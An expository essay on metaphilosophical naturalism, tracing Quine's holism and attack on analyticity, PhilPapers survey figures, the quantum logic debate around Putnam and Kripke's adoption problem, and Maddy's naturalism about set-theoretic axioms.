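# Metaphilosophical naturalism: is philosophy continuous with science?

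## What it means to say that philosophy is continuous with science

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, what its methods are and what it can achieve. Metaphilosophical naturalism, or naturalism for short, is the view that philosophy and the empirical sciences belong to a single inquiry, with the same aim and methods, and that philosophical questions differ from scientific ones mainly in being more general. For example, a biologist might ask what causes a disease, while a philosopher might ask what causation is. The older view, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* describes as dominant for much of the history of philosophy, is that philosophers have their own method and can reach knowledge that the sciences cannot. This method, known as the armchair method, is usually reflection and argument without new observations.

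The question of whether time passes illustrates the difference. Most people think that the present is special, that yesterday has gone and tomorrow has not arrived, and that the line between them moves. Philosophers who agree are called A-theorists. B-theorists hold that events are ordered from earlier to later but that nothing moves along this order. On their view, "now" picks out a moment much as "here" picks out a place.

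Traditional philosophers would start from the idea that time passes and ask whether it is coherent. One might argue that if time passes, it passes at some rate, and the only candidate is one second per second. But seconds divided by seconds is just the number one, which is not a speed. An A-theorist can reply that passage is not meant to be a kind of motion. Neither side uses measurements of time or thinks they would help.

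Naturalists asking whether time passes would start with physics. In special relativity, two observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, and nothing in the theory makes one of them right and the other wrong. The theory therefore doesn't include a single present for the whole universe. They would then turn to psychology to find out why time still seems to pass.

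The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because traditional philosophers may know relativity well and answer that physicists have left the present out. Naturalists then have to argue that this omission counts against the present, which they cannot establish by measurement. The two camps disagree about which considerations could settle the matter. This disagreement shows up faintly in survey data: *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) found a modest correlation (0.243) between naturalism and the B-theory of time among professional philosophers.

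### The terms of the dispute

Two pairs of terms come up constantly. A belief is a priori if its justification does not depend on experience, and a posteriori if it does. The stock example of an a priori belief is that seven and five make twelve, while the belief that it is raining is a posteriori. A child needs experience to learn what "seven" means, but on the usual view experience does not justify the sum. A sentence is analytic if it is true by meaning alone, like "all bachelors are unmarried", and synthetic if its truth depends partly on how the world is, like "most bachelors own a kettle".

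The a priori–a posteriori distinction concerns how people know something, the analytic–synthetic distinction concerns what makes it true, and the case for naturalism depends heavily on how the two are related. If philosophers can know synthetic truths a priori, they have their own way of learning facts about the world, and naturalism is false. If only analytic truths can be known a priori, armchair work is still possible, but it yields knowledge of meanings. Many empiricists have been content with that, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an empiricist who accepts such analytic truths need not be a naturalist. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, the central figure in modern naturalism, denied that there is any real division between analytic and synthetic truths, which leaves armchair philosophy without a subject matter of its own.

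In conceptual analysis, the most familiar armchair technique, a philosopher proposes a definition of a concept and tests it against judgments about cases. Suppose the definition is that knowledge is justified true belief. A woman glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and forms a true belief about the time. Her belief is justified, because she has good reason to trust the clock, but most philosophers judge at once that she does not know the time, so the definition fails. Unreflective judgments like this one, whether about cases or principles, are called intuitions, and conceptual analysis works only if they are good evidence.

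### Four claims that share a name

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) opens by conceding that the word has no very precise meaning, and offers a sociological reason. Most philosophers like the label, so those with weak commitments define it loosely enough to include themselves, while those with strong ones set the bar higher. At least four claims go under the name:

- Philosophers must not contradict what scientists have found.
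- Philosophers should use scientific results in building their theories.
- Philosophy has no method of its own.
- There is no first philosophy, meaning no inquiry prior to science that could justify or correct science from outside.

Tsou, in *Philosophical Naturalism and Empirical Approaches to Philosophy*, similarly distinguishes consistency with science, continuity of method and guidance by results. He calls consistency a platitude among many contemporary analytic philosophers, and finds fewer who accept either of the other two. That seems right, since a philosopher who spent a career analysing the concept of a promise without ever reading a scientific journal would be unlikely to contradict any scientific finding.

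Using scientific results is more demanding, but it does not require any particular view of method. An ethicist might learn from zoologists that fish feel pain and then work out by armchair reasoning what people owe to fish. Conversely, some metaphysicians claim continuity of method but can do much of their work without recent laboratory results. According to *Naturalistic metaphysics at sea* (Haug 2018), many metaphysicians take their procedure to be "quasi-scientific": they compare theories of what exists for simplicity, insight, and fit with other fields, common-sense belief and intuitions about thought experiments.

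Even those who agree that philosophy has no special method can disagree about whether philosophers should change their methods. In *Aspirational Naturalism*, McLeod (2017) distinguishes reformists, who think philosophers' methods differ from scientists' and ought to change, from "vindicatory" naturalists, who think philosophers' methods are already scientific enough. A reformist sees reliance on intuitions as a bad habit, while a vindicatory naturalist can point out that physicists also use thought experiments.

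René Descartes gave the classic argument for a first philosophy as the foundation of inquiry. He held that rules for deciding what to believe must rest on reason alone, because rules based on experience would be open to the same sceptical doubts that made people look for rules in the first place. A century later, David Hume instead explained how people come to believe things through habits of association, and drew his norms of inquiry from experience and practice. Naturalists side with Hume. Their favourite image comes from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared inquirers to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea, with no dry dock. Quine adopted the image, and wrote that reality is to be identified and described "within science itself, and not in some prior philosophy".

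Haug points out that denying that any philosophy comes before science does not imply that philosophy is part of science, or continuous with it. Philosophers might have no starting point independent of science and still do a different job from scientists.

Rudolf Carnap, Quine's teacher and opponent, distinguished questions that arise inside a way of speaking, which he called a linguistic framework, from questions about the framework as a whole. "Is there a prime number above a hundred?" is a question inside the framework of arithmetic, and it has a true answer. Carnap held that "Are there really any numbers?", which looks like a deeper question of the same sort, makes sense only as a practical question about whether it is advisable to talk in terms of numbers at all. Philosophers who follow him do not provide a foundation for science. But when they ask about a whole framework, they are evaluating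 a language, and their verdict is not a theory that could be true or false.

To get from "no first philosophy" to continuity, Quine also had to deny that there is any important difference between choosing a framework and choosing a theory within it. On this view, to use Haug's example, the same kinds of consideration bear on whether numbers exist as on whether the human brain has one general reward system or several special ones. Someone who thinks the difference is important can reject first philosophy and still refuse to call philosophy a science.

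The Canberra Plan is another kind of mixed case. Its best-known advocate, the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson, starts from a scientific description of the world and asks where everything else fits into it. Solidity is an easy example. Jackson first collects what everyone takes for granted about solid things, such as that they keep their shape and that other objects do not pass through them. He then checks whether a description in the terms of physics entails that something behaves this way. It does, because the forces between molecules are enough to produce this behavior, so solidity fits into the scientific description. If nothing in that description had matched, he would have concluded that solidity does not exist. Belief and moral value are much harder to fit in.

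Jackson starts from scientific findings and respects them, and Haug quotes a description of his project as the most influential self-proclaimed naturalistic approach in metaphysics. Yet the project's first step is conceptual analysis, including intuitions about possible cases, and Tsou lists conceptual analysis among the a priori methods that naturalists want to replace or at least supplement. Haug sides with the stricter naturalists and holds that agreement with what people believed before theorising should not constrain metaphysics at all.

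### A claim about what exists

All four claims concern inquiry, whereas ontological naturalism concerns what exists. On this view, nothing exists beyond the natural world or, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as central, everything in space and time is physical or made up of physical things. People who accept one kind of naturalism often accept the other. In the 2009 data, Bourget and Chalmers found that rejecting naturalism about philosophy correlated with rejecting physicalism about the mind at 0.497, one of the strongest correlations between any two views.

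A philosopher can accept naturalism about method or naturalism about what exists without accepting the other. Early followers of Isaac Newton posited special mental and vital forces alongside gravity and magnetism. They were not physicalists, but they treated the mind's influence on the body as one more natural force to investigate. A philosopher who tried to prove from the concept of causation alone that only bodies exist would be using a traditional method to defend a naturalist picture of the world. Liberal naturalists count reasons and values as part of nature even though no science describes them.

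### Where the view came from and who holds it

The modern label "naturalism" comes from American debates in the first half of the twentieth century. John Dewey urged philosophers to give up the ideal of certainty and adopt the fallible standards of the sciences. Neurath compared knowledge to a boat that sailors must rebuild at sea, and Quine, who adopted the image, turned the theory of knowledge into what he called a chapter of psychology. More recently, Hilary Kornblith studies knowledge as something found in animals, David Papineau argues that philosophers investigate reality in the same way as scientists, and Penelope Maddy assesses the axioms of set theory by the standards of working mathematicians. James Ladyman and Don Ross accept a metaphysical claim only if well-confirmed scientific theories support it, including at least one from fundamental physics.

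It is hard to say precisely how many philosophers agree with them, but David Bourget and David Chalmers have asked philosophers about naturalism in two large surveys for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. In 2009 they invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 931 completed the survey. Of these, 464 (49.8%) accepted or leaned toward naturalism and 241 (25.9%) accepted or leaned toward non-naturalism. The remaining 24.3% gave some other answer or skipped the question.

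The 2020 survey drew on a wider population. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* put naturalism at 50.16% and non-naturalism at 31.12% of 1,549 respondents, after leaving out 236 who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough. The 2009 percentages were slightly lower for both views, but they include people who skipped the question, so the two sets are not directly comparable. For a fairer comparison, PhilPapers matched the 2009 departments with similar ones in 2020 and counted only respondents who chose a single view. On this measure, naturalism fell from 49.8% to 43.2% and non-naturalism from 25.9% to 22.7%, while "other" rose from 24.3% to 34.1%. Some of that shift may be an artefact, since the later survey made it easier to combine answers.

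The larger difficulty is that it is unclear what respondents meant by their answer. The question read "Metaphilosophy: naturalism or non-naturalism?" and gave no definitions. Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge that many of their labels are ambiguous, but they used them because longer descriptions would have introduced new ambiguities. A respondent who thought only that philosophers should not contradict physicists could have given the same answer as a follower of Quine. The 2009 figures suggest that many respondents understood "naturalism" in one of its weaker senses. In that survey, 71.1% said that there is a priori knowledge and 49.8% chose naturalism, so at least 20.9% of all respondents did both. This means that at least two in five of those who chose naturalism accept the kind of knowledge that Quine set out to do without.

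Particular disputes are better evidence than head counts, which cannot show whether philosophy is continuous with science. For each dispute, we can ask what science contributed, what argument contributed, and whether the question changed along the way. If an experiment contributed most, a traditional philosopher can still say that the question was never really philosophical. If argument contributed most, naturalists will reply that scientists argue too, but they then need to explain why the arguments are of the same kind. Investigators also sometimes answer a related question that they know how to test instead of the original one. For example, "Does time pass?" and "Does relativity single out a present moment?" are not obviously the same question, and naturalists and their opponents dispute whether an answer to one is an answer to the other.

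## Changing logic to fit quantum mechanics

Logic is the hardest case for a naturalist. If philosophers know anything without help from experiments, they know that "P" and "if P then Q" together imply "Q". Yet *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) argued that experience could lead us to revise even laws of this kind. In 1968, Hilary Putnam argued that quantum physics had already given us reason to revise logic. His proposal failed, and he eventually withdrew it. It is much less clear whether its failure also counts against Quine.

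### From failed predictions to revisable logic

Quine's argument builds on the French physicist Pierre Duhem's 1906 point that scientists never derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone. In the 1840s, astronomers calculated the path of Uranus from Newton's law of gravitation, a list of the known planets and various assumptions about masses and instruments. Uranus strayed from that path, which showed only that at least one of these assumptions was false, and astronomers had to decide which to give up. Urbain Le Verrier blamed the list of planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of where he had told them to look. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and he later posited another planet, Vulcan, to explain why, but Vulcan does not exist. The false assumption this time was Newton's law, which Einstein replaced in 1915.

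Duhem was writing about physics, but Quine extended the point to all our beliefs, concluding that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". This is confirmation holism, the claim that evidence bears on bodies of belief as a whole rather than on single statements. (In 1951 Quine traced the idea to Carnap's early work, and he credited Duhem only in a later reprint.) Quine compared our beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges, and philosophers now usually speak of a web of belief. The belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street lies near the edge, because we can easily imagine walking down the street, seeing none, and dropping the belief. The laws of physics lie further in, and those of logic and mathematics further still. For Quine, these positions reflect only how likely we are to revise one statement rather than another when something unexpected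 happens.

Many empiricists would have accepted all this for physics but exempted analytic truths, on the grounds that observation cannot refute statements that are true by meaning alone. So Quine had to argue that no such class exists. He began by dividing the supposed analytic truths into two kinds. "No unmarried man is married" is a truth of logic, because it stays true whatever we put in place of "man" and "married". "No bachelor is married" becomes a truth of logic only when we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". So to explain why it is analytic, we have to explain what makes two expressions synonymous.

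Dictionaries don't explain what makes expressions synonymous, since a lexicographer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is reporting that people already use the two expressions alike. Being able to swap two expressions without turning a truth into a falsehood doesn't make them synonyms either, at least in a language that merely describes how things are. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals, so they can be swapped in such a language, but they differ in meaning. Adding the word "necessarily" would separate them, since creatures with hearts necessarily have hearts but do not necessarily have kidneys. Quine objects that only someone who already understands "analytic" can understand "necessarily" in the required sense.

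The remaining proposal was that two statements mean the same if the same experiences would confirm them, and that a statement is analytic if every possible experience would confirm it. This assumes that each statement has its own range of confirming experiences, which contradicts holism. Quine therefore held that the two dogmas of his title, belief in analytic truths and belief in statement-by-statement confirmation, are fundamentally the same.

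Quine conceded that his difficulty was with synonyms, not truths of logic, so his attack on synonymy does not by itself make logic revisable. His holism does, because astronomers who derive a prediction rely on logic as well as on Newton, and if the prediction fails, they could blame the logic instead of the physics. Anyone can hold on to a favourite belief "come what may" by pleading hallucination or amending a law of logic, and conversely "no statement is immune to revision". Quine's example was a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law of excluded middle, which says that either a statement or its negation is true. He asked how this differed in principle from replacing Ptolemy's astronomy with Kepler's.

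If Quine is right, no first philosophy can judge science from outside. Philosophers had tried to base one on immediate experience or on meaning. In 1928 Carnap attempted to construct all the concepts of science from immediate experience. Quine objected that Carnap's rules for assigning colours and other qualities to points in space and time showed how to get the simplest overall picture, but did not translate any single statement into the language of experience. As for meaning, if some truths held by meaning alone, philosophers could establish them first and then hold scientists to them. Without either foundation, a critic of one scientific claim has to rely on other scientific claims. Questions about what exists, including whether there are mathematical objects, are then "on a par with questions of natural science".

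The best-known defence of analyticity came from the Oxford philosophers H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson, in "In Defense of a Dogma" (1956). They observed that people who learn the word "analytic" from a few examples go on to apply it to new ones, and largely agree. That would be surprising if there were no distinction to pick up. They also thought Quine was unreasonable to demand a definition that used no related notion, such as synonymy or necessity. In their example, a man tells us that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of mathematical logic, and we don't believe him. If he tells us instead that the three-year-old is an adult, we don't know what he means.

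Quine can reply that these reactions differ only in degree, and that we are more reluctant to give up some beliefs than others. Grice and Strawson made another point that is harder to answer. They allowed that people might stop accepting any given sentence, but distinguished two ways this could happen. People may change their minds and decide that what the sentence expressed is false, or they may only start using its words with a new meaning. The debate about quantum logic was largely about which of the two was happening.

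### Lines, planes and the distributive law

The law in question is the distributive law, which nobody would doubt in everyday life. If it is Monday and it is either raining or snowing, then either it is Monday and raining or it is Monday and snowing. In general, "p and (q or r)" is equivalent to "(p and q) or (p and r)".

Birkhoff and von Neumann (1936), in *The Logic of Quantum Mechanics*, asked what structure the testable statements of a physical theory have. These statements obey the distributive law in classical mechanics but not in quantum mechanics. Logicians who doubted classical logic had mostly worried about negation, but Birkhoff and von Neumann concluded from mechanics that the distributive law was "the weakest link in the algebra of logic".

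Electron spin is the simplest illustration. Physicists can measure spin along any axis, and the result is always either up or down. Let p be "x-spin is up", q "z-spin is up" and r "z-spin is down". An electron prepared with x-spin up always gives "up" when measured along the x-axis, but along the z-axis it gives "up" half the time and "down" the other half. No preparation makes the results along both axes certain.

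Physicists represent the states of a particle by directions in an abstract space. The full theory uses complex numbers, but a flat diagram is enough for these three statements. A horizontal line through a central point, the origin, represents q, and a vertical line through the same point represents r, since opposite results of the same measurement lie at right angles. The line for p runs between them at 45 degrees. An electron is certain to pass a test if its state lies on the corresponding line. Otherwise, its chance of passing is the square of the cosine of the angle between its state and the line, which for 45 degrees is one half.

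The word "and" stands for whatever two regions have in common. "q or r" stands for the smallest region that contains both lines and that experimenters can test for, which is the whole plane. If two states belong to a testable region, so does any combination of them. The two lines alone form a cross, and no quantum test corresponds to it, because combining a horizontal state with a vertical one gives a slanted one, which is not on the cross. In experimental terms, as Bacciagaluppi (2013) explains in *Is logic empirical?*, "q or r" corresponds to the most stringent test that an electron is certain to pass whenever it is certain to pass the test for q or certain to pass the test for r.

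| Statement | Region |
|---|---|
| p | the 45-degree line |
| q or r | the whole plane |
| p and (q or r) | the 45-degree line |
| p and q | the origin only |
| p and r | the origin only |
| (p and q) or (p and r) | the origin only |

The origin has no direction, so no electron is ever in that state, and it represents a contradiction. "p and (q or r)" is therefore true of an electron with x-spin up, but "(p and q) or (p and r)" cannot be true of anything. Birkhoff and von Neumann used a different example with the same structure, in which q and r place a particle on opposite sides of a plane and p describes a state symmetric about that plane.

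Bacciagaluppi calls such a logic local, meaning that it suits a particular class of statements, in this case those about which tests a physical system is certain to pass. We discovered empirically that these statements don't obey the distributive law, since they would have obeyed it if all physics were classical. A defender of classical logic can accept this discovery and still use classical logic for everything else, including reasoning about lines and planes.

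### Putnam's claim about the true logic

In "Is Logic Empirical?" (1968), Putnam made the much stronger claim that quantum logic is the true logic for every subject, and that recognising this would remove the paradoxes of quantum mechanics.

Putnam's model was geometry. People took the laws of Euclid to be necessary truths for thousands of years, as Putnam (1974) points out in *How to Think Quantum-Logically*. A traveller who claimed to have passed the same point twice while going in a straight line and never turning back would have seemed to be contradicting himself. General relativity allows such journeys. Physicists could have kept Euclid's geometry, but only by introducing mysterious forces or other oddities to account for what they observed. Putnam thought that those who kept classical logic in quantum mechanics had to accept similar oddities.

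Giving up the distributive law seemed to have great advantages. Putnam imagined a particle called Oscar that has a position and has a momentum. It doesn't follow that Oscar has some particular position together with some particular momentum, because that step relies on a form of the distributive law. A measurement of position would then reveal where Oscar already was. The rule that no particle has a definite position and a definite momentum at once would become a law of logic, rather than a limit on what observers can find out.

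Quantum logic ran into trouble with the measurement problem. When physicists apply the basic equation of quantum mechanics to both a particle and the device measuring it, they generally get a combined state in which the device has no definite reading. In Erwin Schrödinger's version, a cat whose fate depends on a particle ends up neither definitely alive nor definitely dead. Putnam answered that "the cat is alive or the cat is dead" remains true in quantum logic, so there is a fact about the cat. But this inference works only for the classical "or". In quantum logic, if an electron has x-spin up, "z-spin is up or z-spin is down" is true even though neither half is. The same could hold of the cat, so the truth of the whole statement does not show that the cat is definitely alive or definitely dead.

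Bacciagaluppi points out in Putnam's defence that logicians had not fully worked out the semantics of quantum logic by 1968. He also considers a more charitable reading, on which particles have definite hidden values that obey classical logic. But Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker had proved in 1967 that no one can consistently assign such values to all quantities independently of how they are measured. More elaborate assignments avoid this theorem but require influences between distant particles. In any case, a hidden level that obeys classical logic would mean that quantum logic is not the true logic of everything.

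Gardner (1971) argued that Putnam's solutions did not work and that physicists could resolve the paradoxes without changing logic. By 1994, Putnam himself agreed that quantum logic does not solve the measurement problem. According to Williamson's *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory*, Putnam retracted the proposal in 2005.

Michael Dummett, who had his own doubts about classical logic, raised objections in 1976 that would apply even if the physics had worked out. The first, as Bacciagaluppi reports them, is that to revise logic, Putnam had to show that his new "or" replaces the old one rather than just adding another alongside it. The second is that quantum phenomena cannot force anyone to change logic rather than some other belief, so the choice needs a philosophical argument. Dummett also thought that Putnam's realism undermined his proposal. Someone who holds that every statement about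 a particle is determinately true or false can define "q or r" as true when at least one of q and r is true, and the distributive law follows.

A quantum logician can reply that the classical "or" is meaningless because no measurable quantity corresponds to it. But every physical object is a quantum system, so ordinary remarks about cats and furniture would be meaningless too, and it would be a mystery why classical logic has worked so well, especially in mathematics. Hellman (1980), in *Quantum Logic and Meaning*, asked why, if quantum logic is real logic, it does not apply to sets or natural numbers.

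Dummett's second objection is awkward for naturalists, but not decisive. Quine never thought that experience dictated a particular revision, and what philosophical argument must add here depends partly on physics. Bacciagaluppi reviews the main rival accounts of measurement. Two of them keep a single definite outcome, either by adding exact particle positions to the theory or by adding random collapses of the quantum state. On these accounts, quantum logic can at most coexist with classical logic. On the many-worlds account, in which every outcome occurs on some branch, he thinks a case can be made that the classical connectives emerge from the quantum ones. He also describes imaginary worlds whose physics differs somewhat from ours and whose inhabitants might reasonably revise their logic. Quine needed only the possibility of evidence for such a revision, whereas Putnam needed evidence for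 one in this world. Hellman likewise held that the general question of whether logic is quasi-empirical stays open even if quantum logic fails.

### Whether a new logic is a new subject

Quine did not side with the quantum logicians. In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970) he wrote that when a deviant logician tries to deny an accepted law, "he only changes the subject". If someone asserts both a statement and what looks like its negation, we should conclude that his word "not" does not mean negation. By the same reasoning, a physicist who uses "or" for the smallest region containing two lines has changed the meaning of "or".

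Despite this apparent retreat, the 1970 book still treats logic as open to revision in principle, as Quine did in 1951 when he compared a change in logic to a change in astronomy. Quine added in 1970 that someone who abandons the law of excluded middle may have good reasons for changing the subject. Scientists could replace the old "or" because a new one served them better, and logic would then have changed in response to experience.

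Saying that the quantum logician has changed the subject implies a change of meaning rather than a change of mind. Grice and Strawson defended that distinction, but it is in tension with Quine's claim that it is nonsense to divide the truth of a single statement into a linguistic part and a factual part. To avoid this tension, Quine relied on translation. A good translator avoids attributing obvious falsehoods to people, and few things are as obvious as the laws of logic. But translators avoid attributing any obvious falsehood, including the denial that it is raining in a downpour, so this gives logic no special status. The principle also allows exceptions when the speaker has plainly understood the obvious view and rejects it.

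Williamson argues that deviant logicians are usually exceptions of this kind. They accuse their classical colleagues of making mistakes, which would be pointless if they were only proposing new meanings for old words. He had talked and corresponded with Dummett, Putnam and others for years, and never found a reason to interpret their "or" and "not" as anything but the ordinary English words. Two physicists with different theories of gold can both talk about gold, because the word belongs to a shared language and its reference does not depend on each speaker's theory. Williamson thinks the same is true of "or". His argument is convincing about philosophers who say that classical reasoning is mistaken, as Putnam did. It is less convincing about a physicist who introduces a symbol and stipulates that it stands for the smallest region containing two others.

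### The adoption problem

Saul Kripke raised a different objection in lectures in 1974. He argued against the idea that people could adopt a logic as they adopt a scientific theory. His objection circulated informally for decades and became widely discussed after Romina Padró reconstructed it in her 2015 dissertation. *The Question of Logic* (Kripke 2024) is an edited version of one of the lectures.

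Imagine a man who has never reasoned from a general statement to one of its instances. He accepts that all ravens are black, and he can see a raven in a box, but it doesn't occur to him to conclude that this raven is black. We tell him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and he believes us. But this is itself a universal statement. To apply it to the statement about ravens, he would have to reason from a general statement to an instance, which he cannot do. Only someone who already reasons this way could use our advice, and he wouldn't need it. The rule that takes us from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" raises the same difficulty, because any statement of the rule has the form "if you have these premises, you may draw this conclusion". Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) note in *How to adopt a logic* that the argument extends one that Quine himself used against the view that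 logical truths are conventions.

Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, examine the argument's assumptions. It assumes that following a rule is a kind of inference, as when a chess player recalls the conditions for castling, checks that they hold and concludes that she may castle. Many philosophers hold instead that following a rule can consist simply in being disposed to act in the right way. The argument also does not rule out that a community could start reasoning in a new way without ever considering a rule. Our ancestors may have come to reason from the general to the particular in this way, and the habit might still be justified by its success in science.

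The problem also probably doesn't affect the revisions that people have actually proposed. Cohnitz and Nicolai argue that it affects no significant case. Quantum logicians want to drop the distributive law, and people don't need to rely on a rule to give it up. The same is true of dropping the law of excluded middle.

But dropping the distributive law affects other reasoning, and Kripke argued separately that attempts to do without it undermine fundamental patterns of thought. Reasoning by cases is an example. Suppose that an electron has x-spin up (p), and that its z-spin is up (q) or down (r). If it is up, we have "p and q", which is a contradiction in quantum logic. If it is down, we have "p and r", another contradiction. By ordinary standards this refutes our starting assumption, p, so a quantum logician must forbid us to carry p into the two cases. The restriction is coherent, but detectives,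 judges and mathematicians constantly reason by cases and routinely carry over what they already know. Anyone who accepts the restriction for all subjects has to reconstruct a great deal of reasoning that seemed sound.

Williamson grants that people cannot adopt a logic in Kripke's sense, but denies that this makes logic special, because people do not adopt physical theories in that way either. Coming to accept a physical theory involves acquiring new habits of thought as well as assenting to new sentences. A schoolboy who is unconvinced by mathematical induction may use it because his teacher tells him to, and eventually find it natural. Someone persuaded by arguments against the law of excluded middle can train himself to stop relying on it. People can also learn to reason by imitating others, without deriving anything from a verbal rule.

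Williamson compares untrained reasoning to the intuitive physics that everyone uses to catch a ball. Logicians sometimes correct untrained reasoning, just as physicists correct intuitive physics. Aristotle and his medieval followers accepted the inference from "every F is G" to "some F is G". Modern logicians reject it because "every F is G" counts as true when there are no Fs.

Others have developed the comparison with science in different ways. Graham Priest distinguishes the logic that people use from the theories of logic that they teach, and holds that logicians should choose among the theories by weighing criteria such as simplicity and fit with judgments about particular arguments. Ole Hjortland also thinks that logicians should choose theories by how well they explain the evidence, and takes these theories to be about which arguments are valid. Williamson disagrees about the subject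 matter. He takes the law that everything is identical with itself, for example, to be a very general claim about the world rather than a claim about arguments in particular.

Boghossian and Wright hold that some basic principles are nevertheless exceptional, because revising a theory requires reasoning. Astronomers could use Mercury's orbit as evidence against Newton's law only because they could work out what the law predicted. Someone who proposes to revise a law of logic must also work out what would follow from the change, which requires some logic. Boghossian and Wright add that when a paradox leads logicians to give up a plausible principle, they are revising logic on a priori grounds, not empirical ones.

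A follower of Quine can answer that we need some logic at every stage, but that it can change from one stage to the next. This works well for the distributive law, which people can do without while they consider whether to keep it. It works much less well for the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", since it is hard to see how anyone could weigh the case for giving up that step without using it.

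Williamson's version of continuity differs from Quine's. He gives sensory experience no special authority over logic and counts anything we know as evidence. He also thinks that classical logic is a better theory than its rivals. On this view, logicians choose between theories much as scientists do, although no experiment has yet led them to give up a law of logic.

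## Choosing new axioms for set theory

Set theorists, like logicians, have to choose between rival theories. The standard axioms leave some basic questions open, and some of the proposed new axioms contradict one another. Quine thought that the needs of science should guide the choice. Penelope Maddy thinks that mathematicians should choose axioms that serve the aims of mathematics, and that Quine misdescribed how both physicists and mathematicians work.

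### The continuum hypothesis

The most famous of the open questions is about the sizes of infinite collections. Two collections have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. There are as many even numbers as integers, for example, because we can pair each integer with its double. In 1874 Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers, which correspond to the points on a line, than integers. He later gave a simpler proof, which starts with a supposed list of all the real numbers between 0 and 1. We can write down a decimal that differs from the first number on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. This number is not on the list, so the list is incomplete.

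Cantor conjectured in 1878 that no collection is larger than the integers but smaller than the real numbers. This is the continuum hypothesis.

Mathematicians usually work from the ZFC axioms, named after Ernst Zermelo and Abraham Fraenkel, with a C for the axiom of choice. The axioms state, for instance, that there is an infinite set and that every set has a set of all its subsets. Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that nobody can refute the continuum hypothesis from these axioms, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that nobody can prove it from them either. (Both results assume that the axioms are consistent.)

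Gödel built a restricted universe of sets, which he called L, in stages, admitting at each stage only sets that a formula can define from earlier ones. The ZFC axioms and the continuum hypothesis are all true in L, so the hypothesis cannot contradict the axioms. Cohen invented forcing, a method that let him add so many new real numbers to a universe that the hypothesis became false.

Gödel's construction also suggests a new axiom, that every set appears somewhere in the construction. Set theorists write this as "V = L", where V is the universe of all sets. V = L implies the continuum hypothesis, but nearly all set theorists reject V = L.

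### Quine's answer and Maddy's objections

Quine believed in mathematical objects because of the indispensability argument. Scientists state their theories in mathematical terms, and attempts to do without mathematics, including one by Quine and Nelson Goodman in 1947, have not succeeded. According to the argument, we should believe our best scientific theories, and by confirmation holism, the evidence for a theory supports all of it, including its mathematics. These theories imply that numbers exist, just as they imply that molecules do, so we have the same sort of reason to believe in both.

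The argument covers only the mathematics that scientists need, and they have no use for the largest sets that set theorists study. Quine accepted a few extra sets to keep the theory simple and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2008), called the rest mathematical recreation. In "Three Forms of Naturalism", Maddy describes how he later granted that statements about these sets are meaningful, because only an unnatural grammar would exclude them. Since no observation bears on these statements, he proposed to judge them by simplicity and economy. He therefore favoured V = L, which rules out "the more gratuitous flights of higher set theory" and implies the continuum hypothesis.

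Maddy objects that physicists do not treat everything in a successful theory as confirmed. By 1900 atomic theory had long been successful in chemistry and increasingly in physics, so it had all the virtues Quine asked for. But scientists were not satisfied that atoms existed until Jean Perrin verified predictions Einstein had made in 1905. Physicists are more relaxed about mathematics. They treat water as continuous when they calculate how it flows, although they know it consists of molecules. General relativity represents space-time as continuous, but physicists regard it as an open question whether it really is. If they choose their mathematics for convenience, the success of their theories is not evidence that mathematical objects exist.

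These examples are good evidence against holism, but it is less clear that they are evidence against the existence of numbers. A physicist who doubts that space-time is continuous doubts a claim about space-time, not about the real numbers. Numbers also could never pass a test like Perrin's, because nothing can detect them. Some defenders of the indispensability argument now rely on cases where mathematics seems to explain something. Alan Baker's example is the cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years. Both numbers are prime, and insects with a prime cycle coincide less often with predators that also appear in cycles.

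Maddy's objection about mathematicians is harder to answer. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, he did not ask whether physicists had a use for it. Holding mathematicians to the needs of science might also harm science. In a panel discussion that Feferman, Friedman and colleagues published in 2000, Maddy pointed out that nobody needed non-Euclidean geometry for science when mathematicians developed it. Physicists later found it essential.

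### Second philosophy

Maddy calls her approach second philosophy, in contrast to Descartes's first philosophy. *Second Philosophy* (Maddy 2007) describes an imaginary inquirer rather than trying to define science. The inquirer starts from common sense and what she perceives, moves on to experiments and theories, and keeps checking and improving her methods. If asked why she believes in atoms, she cites Perrin's experiments rather than saying that she believes what scientists believe.

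When this inquirer studies science itself, she notices that her best theories depend on mathematics and that mathematicians prove theorems instead of doing experiments. She judges their methods by how well they serve the aims of mathematics, whereas Quine held mathematicians to the standards of science. She does so because those methods produced the mathematics she relies on, and the parts that scientists use are too entangled with the rest to separate. She still uses ordinary scientific methods to answer philosophical questions about mathematics, such as what sets are.

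Maddy's view is thus an unusual kind of naturalism. Philosophers get no method of their own, but mathematicians do.

### The case against V = L

Maddy's argument starts from what set theory is for. Mathematicians can translate almost everything they do into statements about sets. This gives them, among other benefits, a shared way of settling what exists. To find out whether there is an object of a certain kind, they look for one among the sets. But they don't learn from the translation what numbers really are, as Maddy (2017) explains in *Set-theoretic foundations*. Zermelo and John von Neumann represented the number two by different sets, and there is no principled reason to think that either set is the real number two.

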